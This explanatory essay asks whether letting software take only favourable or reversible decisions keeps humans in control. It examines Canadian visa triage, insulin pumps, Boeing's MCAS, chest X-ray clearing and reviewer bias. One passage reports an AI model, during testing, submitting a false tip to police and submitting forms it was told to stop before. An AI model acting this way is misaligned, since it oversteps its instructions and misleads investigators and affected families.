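# Does letting AI take only the favourable or reversible decision keep humans in control?

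## What one-directional authority is and what it promises

One-directional authority lets software take one kind of decision alone but requires a person to take the opposite kind. Usually the software may approve, for example by granting a travel permit, authorising payment for a treatment or clearing a medical scan as normal. Only a person may make the adverse decision to refuse the permit, deny the payment or report a disease. Engineers set similar limits on software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. An agent may edit a draft without asking, for example, but must get a person's consent before deleting a database.

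Organisations typically adopt the design when they have more cases than their staff can handle and do not want a machine to turn anyone down. They present it as a way to work faster while people stay in control of the decisions that do harm. That control depends a good deal on how people judge a case after software has sorted it.

In this design, a sorting rule divides the incoming cases using a threshold and either a model or a set of written criteria. Cases that clear the threshold enter the automatic path, where the software approves them, normally without anyone looking. The rest go to the review queue, where a reviewer, such as a visa officer, a doctor or a programmer, can approve or refuse them. Only a person can therefore refuse a case. Whoever sets the threshold also determines how much work reaches the reviewer and what kind.

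### Favourable decisions and recoverable ones

Two ideas can justify leaving a decision to software. One is that the decision favours the person affected, and the other is that someone can put it right if it turns out to be wrong. A decision can meet one of these conditions without the other, but they are easy to confuse because some decisions meet both. A travel permit, for example, is welcome to its holder and can be revoked.

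When an insurer's software approves an operation, the decision favours the patient, but nobody can undo the operation afterwards. Refusing a work permit is unfavourable but arguably reversible. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), a questionnaire it completed for its work-permit tools, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) classed the effects of the decision as "reversible". It reasoned that a refused applicant has 90 days to apply again, that the Federal Court can review the refusal, and that the department approves many people it has refused before. If reversibility were the only standard, software could issue those refusals.

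The rating also depends on whose circumstances are considered. *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021), which draws on interviews with Canadian officials, gives the example of an applicant who wants to visit a dying relative. That person can apply again after a refusal, but perhaps too late to see the relative.

### Canada's visitor visas

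IRCC's system for visitor visas, which is unusually well documented, can take only the favourable decision. An applicant must be both eligible and admissible. To be eligible, they must meet the terms of the programme, which include satisfying an officer that they will leave Canada when their stay ends. Admissibility depends on security, criminal record, health and similar grounds.

After a pilot in 2017, the department began using the system in 2018 on online applications from China and India. On 24 January 2022, IRCC (2022) announced that it was extending the system to all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada, and reported that the system had helped sort and process more than a million applications.

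The House of Commons Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration described the stages using the department's replies. Software first applies rules written by experienced visa officers. It sends a file straight to an officer if the file needs extra documents, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone, or has features that officers associate with refusal, such as a past conviction. The software then sorts the remaining applications into three tiers of complexity, using rules that a machine-learning program derived from thousands of past officer decisions. It approves eligibility for applications in Tier 1, the simplest, while officers judge eligibility for those in Tiers 2 and 3. An officer then checks the admissibility of every applicant, including those in Tier 1, and makes the final decision.

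The learned rules take the form of a decision tree. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, drawing on released government files, explains that the program repeatedly splits past applications, each time on one fact about the applicant, to find combinations of facts that reliably led to the same outcome. Each such combination becomes a rule. A Tier 1 approval is therefore a forecast that an officer would have approved the application, not an independent finding that the applicant will go home on time. If officers have been too harsh or too lenient with some group in the past, the forecast will repeat that error.

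In this system the software can decide only eligibility, and an officer still opens every file. The officer can overturn the software's eligibility decision, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. But Nalbandian reports that officers have instructions not to revisit eligibility in Tier 1 unless something relevant turns up during the admissibility check or when they verify the passport. In practice, then, the software's finding stands unless an officer comes across a reason to reopen it.

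IRCC has described the limit on the software in almost the same words for years. "The system never refuses or recommends refusing applications," it wrote in 2022. It repeats the point in its first AI strategy, according to CIC News' *Canada's immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy* (2026). IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, adds that the department trains officers to understand that the lack of an automatic approval does not mean they should refuse an application.

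IRCC also offers the reassurance that officers still approve most of the visitor-record applications its software passes to them. Visitor records let people already in Canada stay longer, and the department refused only 9% of applications for them in 2019. IRCC's *PACP* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, gives a refusal rate of 36% for visitor visas that year, so the reassurance may not apply to those.

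Judging by the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act and the federal directive on automated decisions, the bar on automated refusals seems to be the department's own policy, which it could change. IRCC notes that section 186.1 of the Act permits automated systems to make a decision. The directive allows decisions without direct human involvement for systems at the second of its four impact levels, which is the visitor-visa system's level.

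So far the department has kept the bar and copied the design into other programmes. One recent addition is a tool for study-permit extensions, whose impact assessment was released on 12 November 2025 and is on the Open Government Portal. Immigration News Canada, a trade outlet, put the average processing time for these extensions at 162 days and described the tool as a way to approve routine eligibility immediately. The department refused only 5% of such applications in 2019, so the tool handles a very different group of applicants from the visitor-visa model. The table draws mainly on the department's briefing note and on IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

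| Type of application | Start | What software can approve alone |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic travel authorisation | 2015 | Eligibility, admissibility and the final decision, for some applications |
| Visitor visa | 2018 for China and India, January 2022 for all overseas applications | Eligibility |
| Spouse or partner | Spring 2021 inside Canada, May 2024 overseas | Eligibility of sponsor and applicant |
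| Visitor record | October 2022 | Eligibility |
| Work-permit extension and post-graduation work permit | 2023 (impact assessment) | Eligibility |
| International Experience Canada work permit | November 2023 | Eligibility |
| Study-permit extension | November 2025 (impact assessment) | Eligibility |

The electronic travel authorisation, which most visitors from visa-exempt countries need before they board a flight, is the purest case in the table because software can approve an application without any officer. It is also the largest case, with about 3.9 million approvals and 49,000 refusals by the department in 2019.

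### The case for the design

The best argument for one-directional authority is that it prevents the software error that hurts applicants most. A program with full power over visas could approve or refuse someone when a careful officer would do the opposite. Without the power to refuse, it can't wrongly turn anyone down. If it fails to recognise a sound application, the applicant waits longer and an officer spends time on the file, but the applicant can still get the visa. Wrong approvals remain possible, but they are the milder error for applicants, and an officer still has to clear admissibility before anyone receives a Canadian visitor visa. IRCC goes further in its work-permit assessment, concluding that the tools themselves cause no negative impacts because they neither make nor recommend refusals.

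Another argument for one-directional authority is that it keeps a person responsible for each refusal. An officer makes the refusal and answers for it, and a court can review whether the officer's reasons hold up. Nalbandian reports that a Director General, by approving the officer-written rules, also became the decision-maker of record for every eligibility approval that the system issues. Someone who never opened the files made those decisions only in a limited sense, but this matters less than it would for refusals, since few applicants will contest an approval.

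One-directional authority is also meant to save staff time. In *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), IRCC says that simple files go through the eligibility stage 87% faster with the system, which leaves officers more time for the others. It is less clear how much of the saved time goes to difficult files. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer interviewed for New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend an average of under two minutes on each temporary resident application. An average that low leaves little time to study hard cases, unless officers spend almost no time on the easy ones.

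### Three tests of control

The argument from errors assumes that sorting leaves the officer's judgement of a queued file untouched. Suppose that officers refuse some people from the queue whom they would have approved from an unsorted pile. The software has then caused refusals without issuing any. "Human control" can therefore mean several things, and three questions separate them:

- Does a human act precede every adverse outcome?
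- Would the reviewer have decided the same way had the case arrived unsorted?
- Can people detect and change a bad sorting rule?

According to the published evidence, a human act precedes every refusal of a Canadian visitor visa. This test is the easiest to verify and the easiest to pass, since even an officer who refused every file without reading it would pass.

It is much harder to establish whether the officer would have decided the same way, because nobody observes the same officer seeing the same file fresh. Several known tendencies could change the officer's decision. Automation bias is relying too much on automated output, either by missing what the software did not flag (omission) or by following it when it is wrong (commission). Anchoring is the influence of a first number or suggestion on a later judgement. Alert fatigue is paying less attention to warnings or requests after receiving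 many of them, especially when most prove unimportant.

The department's precautions against such influence vary by type of application. For visitor visas, it doesn't tell officers the sorting rules or the results of the system's analysis, according to the summary of its impact assessment in *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). For work permits, officers see each application's triage result in a spreadsheet but are trained not to let it influence them. Hiding the result removes a source of anchoring, but it may still leave a routing signal, which is what a reviewer can infer from the fact that a case was sent to them.

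In IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, data scientists from another federal department warned that officers who know of an automatic approval might check admissibility less strictly. In its response, IRCC also acknowledged the opposite risk, that officers could refuse files without an automatic approval at a higher rate once the tool was running. This second risk casts doubt on the claim that approve-only tools cause no negative impacts. IRCC's remedies were training, a user manual that leaves out the sorting rules, and full manual assessment of a random sample of applications twice a week. Comparing refusal rates before and after the launch would test the second risk more directly.

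The department's main way of detecting a bad rule in the early visitor-visa system was a blind check. Nalbandian reports that each day officers judged 10% of the Tier 1 files from scratch, without knowing that the software had already found the applicants eligible. Officers and software agreed 99% of the time from the launch until February 2020. This is good evidence that the software rarely approved people whom officers would have refused. The check could not detect the opposite mistake, because a rule that sent too many sound applications from one country to the queue would not show up in a sample drawn from Tier 1.

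Outsiders cannot easily fill that gap. Neither the deciding officers nor the public can see the rules or the data behind them, as the immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo told the parliamentary committee (*Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions*, 2022). IRCC keeps the rules internal to prevent fraud, which is reasonable, since dishonest applicants could use published criteria to work out what to fake. Keeping the rules from officers also protects their independence. But officers handle the queue every day and would be best placed to notice a rule producing bad results, and they do not know the rules. The Standing Committee recommended mandatory independent assessment of the department's tools. New Canadian Media reported in 2026 that no independent review had yet examined whether the triage system produces uneven outcomes.

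## Whether the permitted action is really harmless

One-directional authority makes sense only if the action the software may take alone does little damage when the software is wrong. This is true in some systems and far from true in others.

### Insulin pumps that can only pause

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it as a medicine. An insulin pump supplies a slow background dose, called basal insulin, day and night. Too much insulin can push glucose low enough to cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness, and a sleeping wearer may not notice the warning signs. Some pumps therefore read a glucose sensor and stop the basal insulin when glucose is low or about to be. These pumps can only withhold insulin automatically, and the wearer decides on any extra dose. (Many newer pumps can also raise the dose by themselves.)

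According to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, Medtronic's MiniMed 640G usually pauses insulin when glucose is within 3.9 millimoles per litre (mmol/l) of a low limit that the user has set and the pump forecasts that glucose will be about 1.1 mmol/l above that limit in 30 minutes. With the limit at 3.4, for example, the pump would pause if glucose were below 7.3 and forecast to reach about 4.5 in 30 minutes. If the wearer does nothing, the pump returns to the programmed dose after two hours at most. Tandem's Basal-IQ can resume as soon as glucose starts to rise, as *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* explains.

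The time limit exists because withholding insulin can itself cause harm. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* warns that a long suspension can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. If the sensor reads low when glucose is normal, the wearer goes without basal insulin for up to two hours and their glucose rises, but delivery then resumes even if nobody has noticed the fault.

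The trial evidence is consistent with this. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* covers 11 studies of such pumps with 1,130 participants, and 10 were randomised trials. Trials of Medtronic's earlier algorithm found less low glucose but slightly more high glucose. Ketoacidosis was infrequent, according to *Severe Hypoglycemia*.

Individual trials can be much less clear. In *Intermittent Scanning Glucose Monitoring or Predicted Low Suspend Pump Treatment*, a randomised crossover trial, children used a pump with predictive suspension for one period and an ordinary pump with a hand-scanned sensor for another. Their glucose was below 3.0 mmol/l for 1.42% of the time (about 20 minutes a day) with predictive suspension and 2.27% (about 33 minutes) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.446). No child had a severe low on either system. More than a third of the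 measurements showed no time below 3.0 mmol/l, so there was often no low for the pump to prevent.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

A system with a similar one-way limit contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was ordinary automation, not AI. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose further when it was already high. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It could intervene only in that direction, although it returned the stabiliser to its earlier position once the nose had dropped. A plane whose nose is too high can stall, meaning its wings lose lift, so lowering the nose looked safe to automate.

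MCAS relied on the angle at which the air met the wings. The plane had a sensor for this on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would lower the nose even when the plane was flying normally. Lowering the nose did not correct the false reading, so the condition for stopping was never met.

Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds, and Boeing had not limited the total movement. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go.

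On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, according to the final report of Indonesia's accident investigators. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small to keep the nose up. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Pulling back on the control column, which stopped automatic nose-down movement on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS.

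The pilots could also have used two switches to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, then moved it with a hand wheel. A different crew had done this on the same plane the day before and landed safely. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also used the switches, on 10 March 2019, but by then the stabiliser was tilted well towards nose-down and the plane was flying very fast, with its engines still near take-off power. The force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn, and the switches had also disabled the electric controls that would have moved the stabiliser. The flight data suggest that the crew restored the power, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

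Boeing counted on pilots to recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS movement quickly. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the company had tested this in a simulator without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In the real flights the failed sensor also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree, so the crews had to work out the problem amid several alarms.

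Before US regulators let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed its MCAS software to compare the two sensors and to act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. MCAS also can no longer move the stabiliser further than pilots can overcome by pulling on the column. It still acts in the same direction as before, but it became safer because its total movement was limited and pilots could overcome it.

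### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Most chest X-rays taken for screening show no disease, and radiologists are in short supply. Several companies therefore offer software that reports an X-ray as normal without a radiologist and sends all others to one (some breast-screening programmes sort mammograms in a related way). One company, Oxipit, has European approval to sell its product. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that British hospitals cannot yet use such software unless a person signs the report.

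The largest test under real working conditions was in Moscow, where Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues (2025) ran three commercial products on 575,549 preventive chest examinations (*Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*). The software classed 54.8% of them as normal, which would spare radiologists more than half of the reading. Clinically significant errors occurred in 0.05% of all examinations, or about one in 2,000.

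Such a low figure is less reassuring than it seems, because the miss rate depends heavily on the denominator. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, three of which covered more than half a million films each. The table gives two error rates calculated from the review's counts.

| Study | Films | Share cleared | Cleared films that were abnormal | Abnormal films that the software cleared |
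|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, preventive examinations | 575,549 | 54.8% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa screening centres | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| India, general population | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 0.10% | 33% |

In all three studies, about one cleared film in a thousand was abnormal. But the software missed very different shares of the abnormal films: about one in 900 in Moscow, one in 26 in the Emirates and one in three in India. When disease is rare, a program can clear nearly every film and still be right about almost all of them, so a hospital that checks only how often clearances are correct would rate the three systems equally good.

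The comparison is rough because the reviewers had to calculate most of the counts from published accuracy figures, and they judged the Emirati and Indian studies to be at high risk of bias. The review also shares a lead author with the Moscow study, which the reviewers rated well. The Moscow figures include no false alarms among 260,058 films sent on, probably because that study counted any deviation as abnormal, including age-related changes and traces of old surgery.

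A report of "normal" is what the patient hopes to hear, but it does not help a patient who is ill. A visitor who gets a visa by mistake can still make the trip, whereas a patient whose tumour is missed gets only a delay in treatment. That patient may be worse off than with no X-ray if the family doctor then stops looking for a cause of the symptoms. The patient also has no reason to question a normal result.

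Radiologists also miss abnormalities, so software should be compared with current practice. A Danish study of 1,961 patients at four hospitals, described by the Radiological Society of North America, tested how many chest X-rays software could safely clear. Its lead author, Louis Plesner, said that AI could have reported more than 20% of all the X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than the existing reports contained. That is a good argument for letting software clear X-rays, although Plesner wanted a trial in live use first. But the argument rests on the software's accuracy, because limiting it to "normal" reports does not protect patients whose abnormalities it misses.

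### Why errors on the automatic path go unseen

When hospitals compare software with radiologists in studies, someone also establishes the right answer for the films the software clears. In routine use, nobody would read those films. Radiologists would still discover false alarms when they read the flagged films, but a missed tumour would come to light only if the patient fell ill and someone went back to the earlier film. Nash and colleagues point out that hospitals would lose their usual discrepancy audits, in which staff look for disagreements between readings, and suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the cleared films.

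What researchers call the selective labels problem arises when the decisions themselves determine which cases get a label. A label is the recorded outcome that shows whether a decision was right.

Bail courts have a well-studied version of it. Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, analysed 165,055 cases in which a judge either released a defendant without payment or set bail. Suppose a court wants to know how many defendants would miss their trial if it followed an algorithm instead. The answer has two parts:

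Overall rate of missed trials = (share of cases where algorithm and judge agree × rate in those cases) + (share where they disagree × rate in those cases if the court had followed the algorithm)

If a judge set bail for a defendant whom the algorithm would have released without it, court records cannot show whether that person would have returned to court without bail. Analysts often estimate this by assuming that defendants with the same recorded characteristics behave alike. That assumption fails if judges also respond to something unrecorded, such as a defendant's demeanour, that helps predict who returns. Jung and colleagues developed a way to estimate how much such hidden information could change the results, but it cannot recover the missing outcomes.

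Software that clears cases creates the same kind of gap. In the Emirati study, the software sent radiologists 354,308 films with nothing wrong and cleared 749 that were abnormal. If the centres relied only on the films radiologists saw, they would know about all the false alarms and none of the misses. The software would seem far too cautious, and a manager might reasonably loosen the threshold for clearing films. That would shorten the queue but add misses that nobody counts.

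Visa officers cannot find out whether a refused applicant would have gone home on time, because the applicant never travels. Canada's blind check of Tier 1 files compared the software's approvals with officers' decisions, but did not look at what the visitors later did.

### Noticing a mistake in time

Reversing an action also requires someone to notice that it went wrong. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company was testing the model by having it invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a form for tips about the murder, which the model filled in as a person who might have information. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), it claimed to have seen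 someone matching the description near the street named on the page.

Anthropic had tried to keep the test harmless by restricting what the model could do. Novaknown reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive". They did not prohibit submitting forms. Submitting a form is harmless on most pages, but on a given page it depends on who reads the form and what they do in response.

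Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, while reviewing old test records, and told the police on 7 October. Police had not known about it because their system had marked the notification as spam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, which seems right. But it was the spam filter that kept the tip from detectives, not the limits on the model or any monitoring during the test.

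In principle the police could have deleted the tip in seconds, but for more than two months nobody knew it was there. If detectives had followed it up, deleting it would not have restored their time or undone any hope they had raised in the victim's family. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Novaknown reports that the model several times submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. The action would have been reversible only if someone else's website had worked as the model assumed.

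### When the premise holds

An action counts as recoverable if people can notice a mistake and repair it before the harm becomes permanent. In terms of time:

time to notice + time to repair < time until lasting harm

An insulin pump's pause can usually be undone before it does serious harm, because the harm builds up over hours and the pump resumes by itself, even if nobody notices the pause. On the 737 MAX, crews had minutes to undo the system's action, and doing so became harder as the plane sped up. A missed tumour may go unnoticed until it is too late for treatment to work.

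Designers can check a permitted action against four conditions before treating it as safe:

- A wrong decision does little harm, both to the person it seems to favour and to anyone else. Approving an unnecessary operation fails this condition, even if the patient wanted it.
- The software cannot do serious harm by repeating the action, including when it acts on a false reading.
- Someone checks the outcomes of cases that the software settled alone, or the action expires unless a person renews it.
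- The means of undoing the action still work in the situation that the mistake creates.

If a permitted action does almost no harm when it is wrong, the other conditions matter little. The more harm it can do, the more important it is to detect and repair mistakes.

Canada's automatic approval of eligibility for visitor visas does fairly well by this standard, because an officer still checks admissibility afterwards and the government can revoke a visa. The electronic travel authorisation has less protection before approval, but travellers still meet a border officer when they arrive. For a software agent, editing a draft passes if the program keeps the earlier version and the owner reads the draft before sending it. Sending an email fails, because the agent cannot take back what the recipient has read.

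## How the sorting rule changes the reviewer's task

When software approves the easy cases, it removes mostly sound ones, so a larger share of the cases left for the reviewer merit refusal. That gives even a careful reviewer who sees no score or recommendation a reason to decide differently.

### The threshold and who sets it

A typical sorting model scores each case on something such as the estimated chance that an officer would approve it, and the software approves cases that score above a threshold. With a high threshold, it approves few cases and makes few mistakes, but it leaves many sound applications in the reviewer's queue. If the threshold is low enough for the software to approve most of the sound applications, the queue is shorter and bad cases make up more of it.

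Sorting can change the mix of cases reviewers see a lot, even when bad cases stay rare. In the Emirati study of visa chest X-rays, about 1.5% of all films were abnormal, compared with about 5% of those the software sent to radiologists.

Reviewers seldom choose the threshold themselves. For Canada's visitor visas, each rule that the software learns from past decisions has a "confidence threshold", which is IRCC's term for how reliably the rule predicts an outcome, according to Meurrens Law. IRCC says that people review these rules before it uses them, and that the system cannot adopt new ones on its own. Whoever decides how reliable a rule must be also decides, in effect, how many files an officer has to judge in full.

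A supplier can also change the queue by updating its software. Some breast-screening software gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and a clinic can reserve extra attention for the 10s. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared an older and a newer version of one program on past mammograms. The older version gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version to 93.5%. A clinic that installed the update would send a different set of women for extra attention, even if it kept the same cut-off.

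### A worked example

Suppose an immigration office receives 10,000 applications, of which 8,000 are sound and 2,000 should be refused. Its software approves 6,000 of the sound applications and mistakenly approves 200 that should be refused. The reviewers' queue then holds 2,000 sound applications and 1,800 that should be refused. Applications that should be refused make up 47% of this queue, compared with 20% of all applications.

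Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, can predict how a reviewer should respond. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) explain it plainly in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*. The theory applies when someone has to sort cases into two categories, and cases from different categories can look alike. A visa officer can therefore make two kinds of error: refusing a sound application (a false alarm) or approving one that merits refusal (a miss).

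Suppose everything the reviewer learns from a file adds up to one number, which is higher the more worrying the file is. The numbers for sound applications form a bell curve, and those for applications that merit refusal form another of the same width, centred further to the right. Sensitivity (d′), the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, measures how well the reviewer can tell the groups apart. The decision criterion is the number above which the reviewer refuses. Moving it reduces one kind of error, wrongful refusals or wrongful approvals, only by increasing the other.

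A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 who put the criterion halfway between the peaks would judge about 77% of each group correctly. But halfway is the best place only when the groups are equally large. Locke and Robinson (2021) give the general formula in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*. For a reviewer who considers both errors equally bad, it reduces to this:

best criterion = ln(number of sound applications ÷ number that merit refusal) ÷ d′

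The result is the distance from the halfway point, and a higher value means that the reviewer needs stronger evidence to refuse. With a d′ of 1.5, the steps are as follows:

- **Full pile:** The best criterion is ln(8,000 ÷ 2,000) ÷ 1.5 = 0.924. The reviewer refuses 4.7% of the 8,000 sound applications, which is 376, and approves 56.9% of the 2,000 others, which is 1,138.
- **Queue:** The best criterion is ln(2,000 ÷ 1,800) ÷ 1.5 = 0.070. The reviewer refuses 20.6% of the 2,000 sound applications, which is 412, and approves 24.8% of the 1,800 others, which is 447.

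In the table's middle column, the reviewer works through the queue but still uses the criterion that suited the full pile. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Errors | Full pile | Queue, old criterion | Queue, best criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound applications that the reviewer refuses | 376 | 94 | 412 |
| Bad applications that the reviewer approves | 1,138 | 1,024 | 447 |
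| Bad applications that the software approves | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,515 | 1,319 | 1,059 |

If sorting does not change the reviewer's judgement, as advocates of one-directional authority usually assume, wrongful refusals fall by three quarters (middle column), because the software has already approved most of the people whom the reviewer would have refused by mistake. A reviewer who adapts to the queue makes fewer errors overall but more wrongful refusals than if the office had no software.

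The software approves about 282 sound applicants whom the reviewer would have refused from the full pile. Under the new criterion, however, the reviewer refuses about 318 others whom they would have approved from the full pile. Among the 2,000 sound applicants in the queue, wrongful refusals rise from about 94 to 412. The software refused none of those 318 people and the reviewer was not careless, but the outcome for them depended on the sorting.

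The office could also move the threshold. The next table assumes that the software's scores follow the same two-curve model, with a d′ of about 1.96, the value that fits its approvals in the example.

| Sorting | Size of queue | Share of queue that merits refusal | Sound applicants refused | Risk of refusal for a sound applicant in the queue | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 20% | 376 | 5% | 1,515 |
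| Software approves 50% of sound applications | 5,950 | 33% | 438 | 11% | 1,255 |
| Software approves 75% (the example) | 3,800 | 47% | 412 | 21% | 1,059 |
| Software approves 90% | 2,300 | 65% | 296 | 37% | 978 |

Total errors fall each time the software is allowed to approve more people, and in the last row wrongful refusals also fall below their level without sorting. A manager who looked only at totals would choose that row. The harm falls on the 800 sound applicants whom the software did not recognise, because the reviewer now refuses more than a third of them.

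### How much depends on the assumptions

The example assumes that the reviewer knows the mix and adjusts to it perfectly, but real people usually adjust too little. Locke and Robinson note that healthy observers commonly place their criterion somewhere between the halfway point and the best point. A reviewer who went only half as far as the formula recommends would wrongly refuse about 902 people from the full pile and 432 after sorting. The software would therefore greatly reduce the total, but wrongful refusals among the 2,000 sound applicants in the queue would rise from about 225 to 432.

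Weighting the errors differently doesn't remove the problem either. If the reviewer considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful approval, wrongful refusals are far fewer but still rise after sorting, from about 64 to 120.

The example also assumes that queued files are no harder to judge than the rest. This probably overstates the design's benefit, because software tends to clear the files that look straightforward. If d′ were only 1.0 for queued files, the reviewer would refuse about 545 sound applicants, and total errors would be about 1,369, still fewer than without sorting.

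A modest change in the reviewer's habits can therefore reverse the rise in total wrongful refusals. But sound applicants in the queue face extra risk in every version, as long as the reviewer moves the criterion towards refusal when bad cases become more common.

Whether the reviewer is right to adjust at all depends most on a further assumption, that the reviewer's evidence is independent of the software's score among applications of equal merit. This means the reviewer must learn something from the file that the software did not already use.

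### Counting the same evidence twice

Arriving in the queue is itself evidence about an application. In the example, 90% of the applications that merit refusal end up there, compared with 25% of the sound ones. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 3.6, which is how much more often the software queues a bad application than a sound one. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio:

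odds after routing = odds before × 3.6 = (2,000 ÷ 8,000) × 3.6 = 0.9

At odds of 0.9 to 1, 47% of the queue merits refusal. A reviewer who lowers the criterion from 0.924 to 0.070 is adjusting for the same 3.6-fold rise in the odds, since the criterion moves by ln(3.6) ÷ 1.5.

This reasoning is sound if the reviewer has fresh evidence. Suppose the software sorts applications by travel history, and the officer then interviews the applicant or phones the employer. The routing and what the officer learns are separate clues, and an officer who ignored either would make more mistakes.

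Now suppose the officer has only the file that the software has already read. To take an extreme case, the software queues every applicant with little travel history, a feature of 90% of the bad applications and 25% of the sound ones. An officer who notices the thin travel history correctly raises the chance that the file merits refusal from 20% to 47%, by multiplying the odds by 3.6 (90% divided by 25%). If the officer then treats the software's decision not to approve the file as further evidence and multiplies by 3.6 again, the odds become 3.24 and the probability 76%. The true figure is still 47%, because the software queued the file for the same travel history that the officer had already taken into account.

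The same error can happen in a less obvious way. Officers who work only on the queue get used to refusing about half of what they see. If they also hold a thin travel history against each applicant, they count it twice, because every applicant in this queue has one, so it no longer separates good files from bad.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. Canada's model learned its rules from past officer decisions, so it has probably picked up much of what officers look for. An officer who reads a supporting letter closely may still learn something the model could not. But to avoid double-counting, the officer would have to know which features the model had used and discount them. Canada's visitor-visa officers cannot, because they do not know the sorting rules.

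IRCC's advice to work-permit officers to disregard the triage result is right when the officer and the software rely on the same facts. When the officer has new evidence, ignoring the routing reduces accuracy somewhat, though a department might reasonably accept that so that each applicant's case rests on their own file. Either way, the advice works only if officers can follow it. People may react to the routing itself when they know that a model has deferred a case to them, and officers are also influenced by the mix of cases they see every day.

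### The prevalence effect

Psychologists have studied that second influence for decades, mostly in searches for rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A change in error rates caused by a change in the share of positive cases is called the prevalence effect.

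Wolfe's team later tried several ways of reducing these misses, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only method that helped was interrupting the search with bursts of trials that had many targets and gave people feedback on their answers. This also produced more false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts shifted people's criterion for reporting a target without improving their ability to detect one.

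*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, supports this explanation. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The true average shift may be lower, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts. In most of the experiments, 2% to 5% of images contained a target, and few went above 10%. The results therefore apply better to screening for rare diseases than to a pile of applications in which one in five merits refusal.

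The best evidence from professionals at work comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. They added them so gradually that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, where the cancer rate was 50%.

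The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in normal work but only 12% of the same cancers in the session. All six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Radiologists also flagged more of the healthy mammograms in the session, 27% compared with 20%, although that difference could be due to chance.

Those two conditions differed in more than the cancer rate. In the session, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient would be called back because of their answers, which could have made them more willing to flag a doubtful mammogram. Evans and colleagues thought motivation was an unlikely explanation, since radiologists had more reason to try hard with what they believed were real patients. They added that a test that changed only the cancer rate would be nearly impossible, because radiologists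 would notice at once if half of their ordinary mammograms showed cancer.

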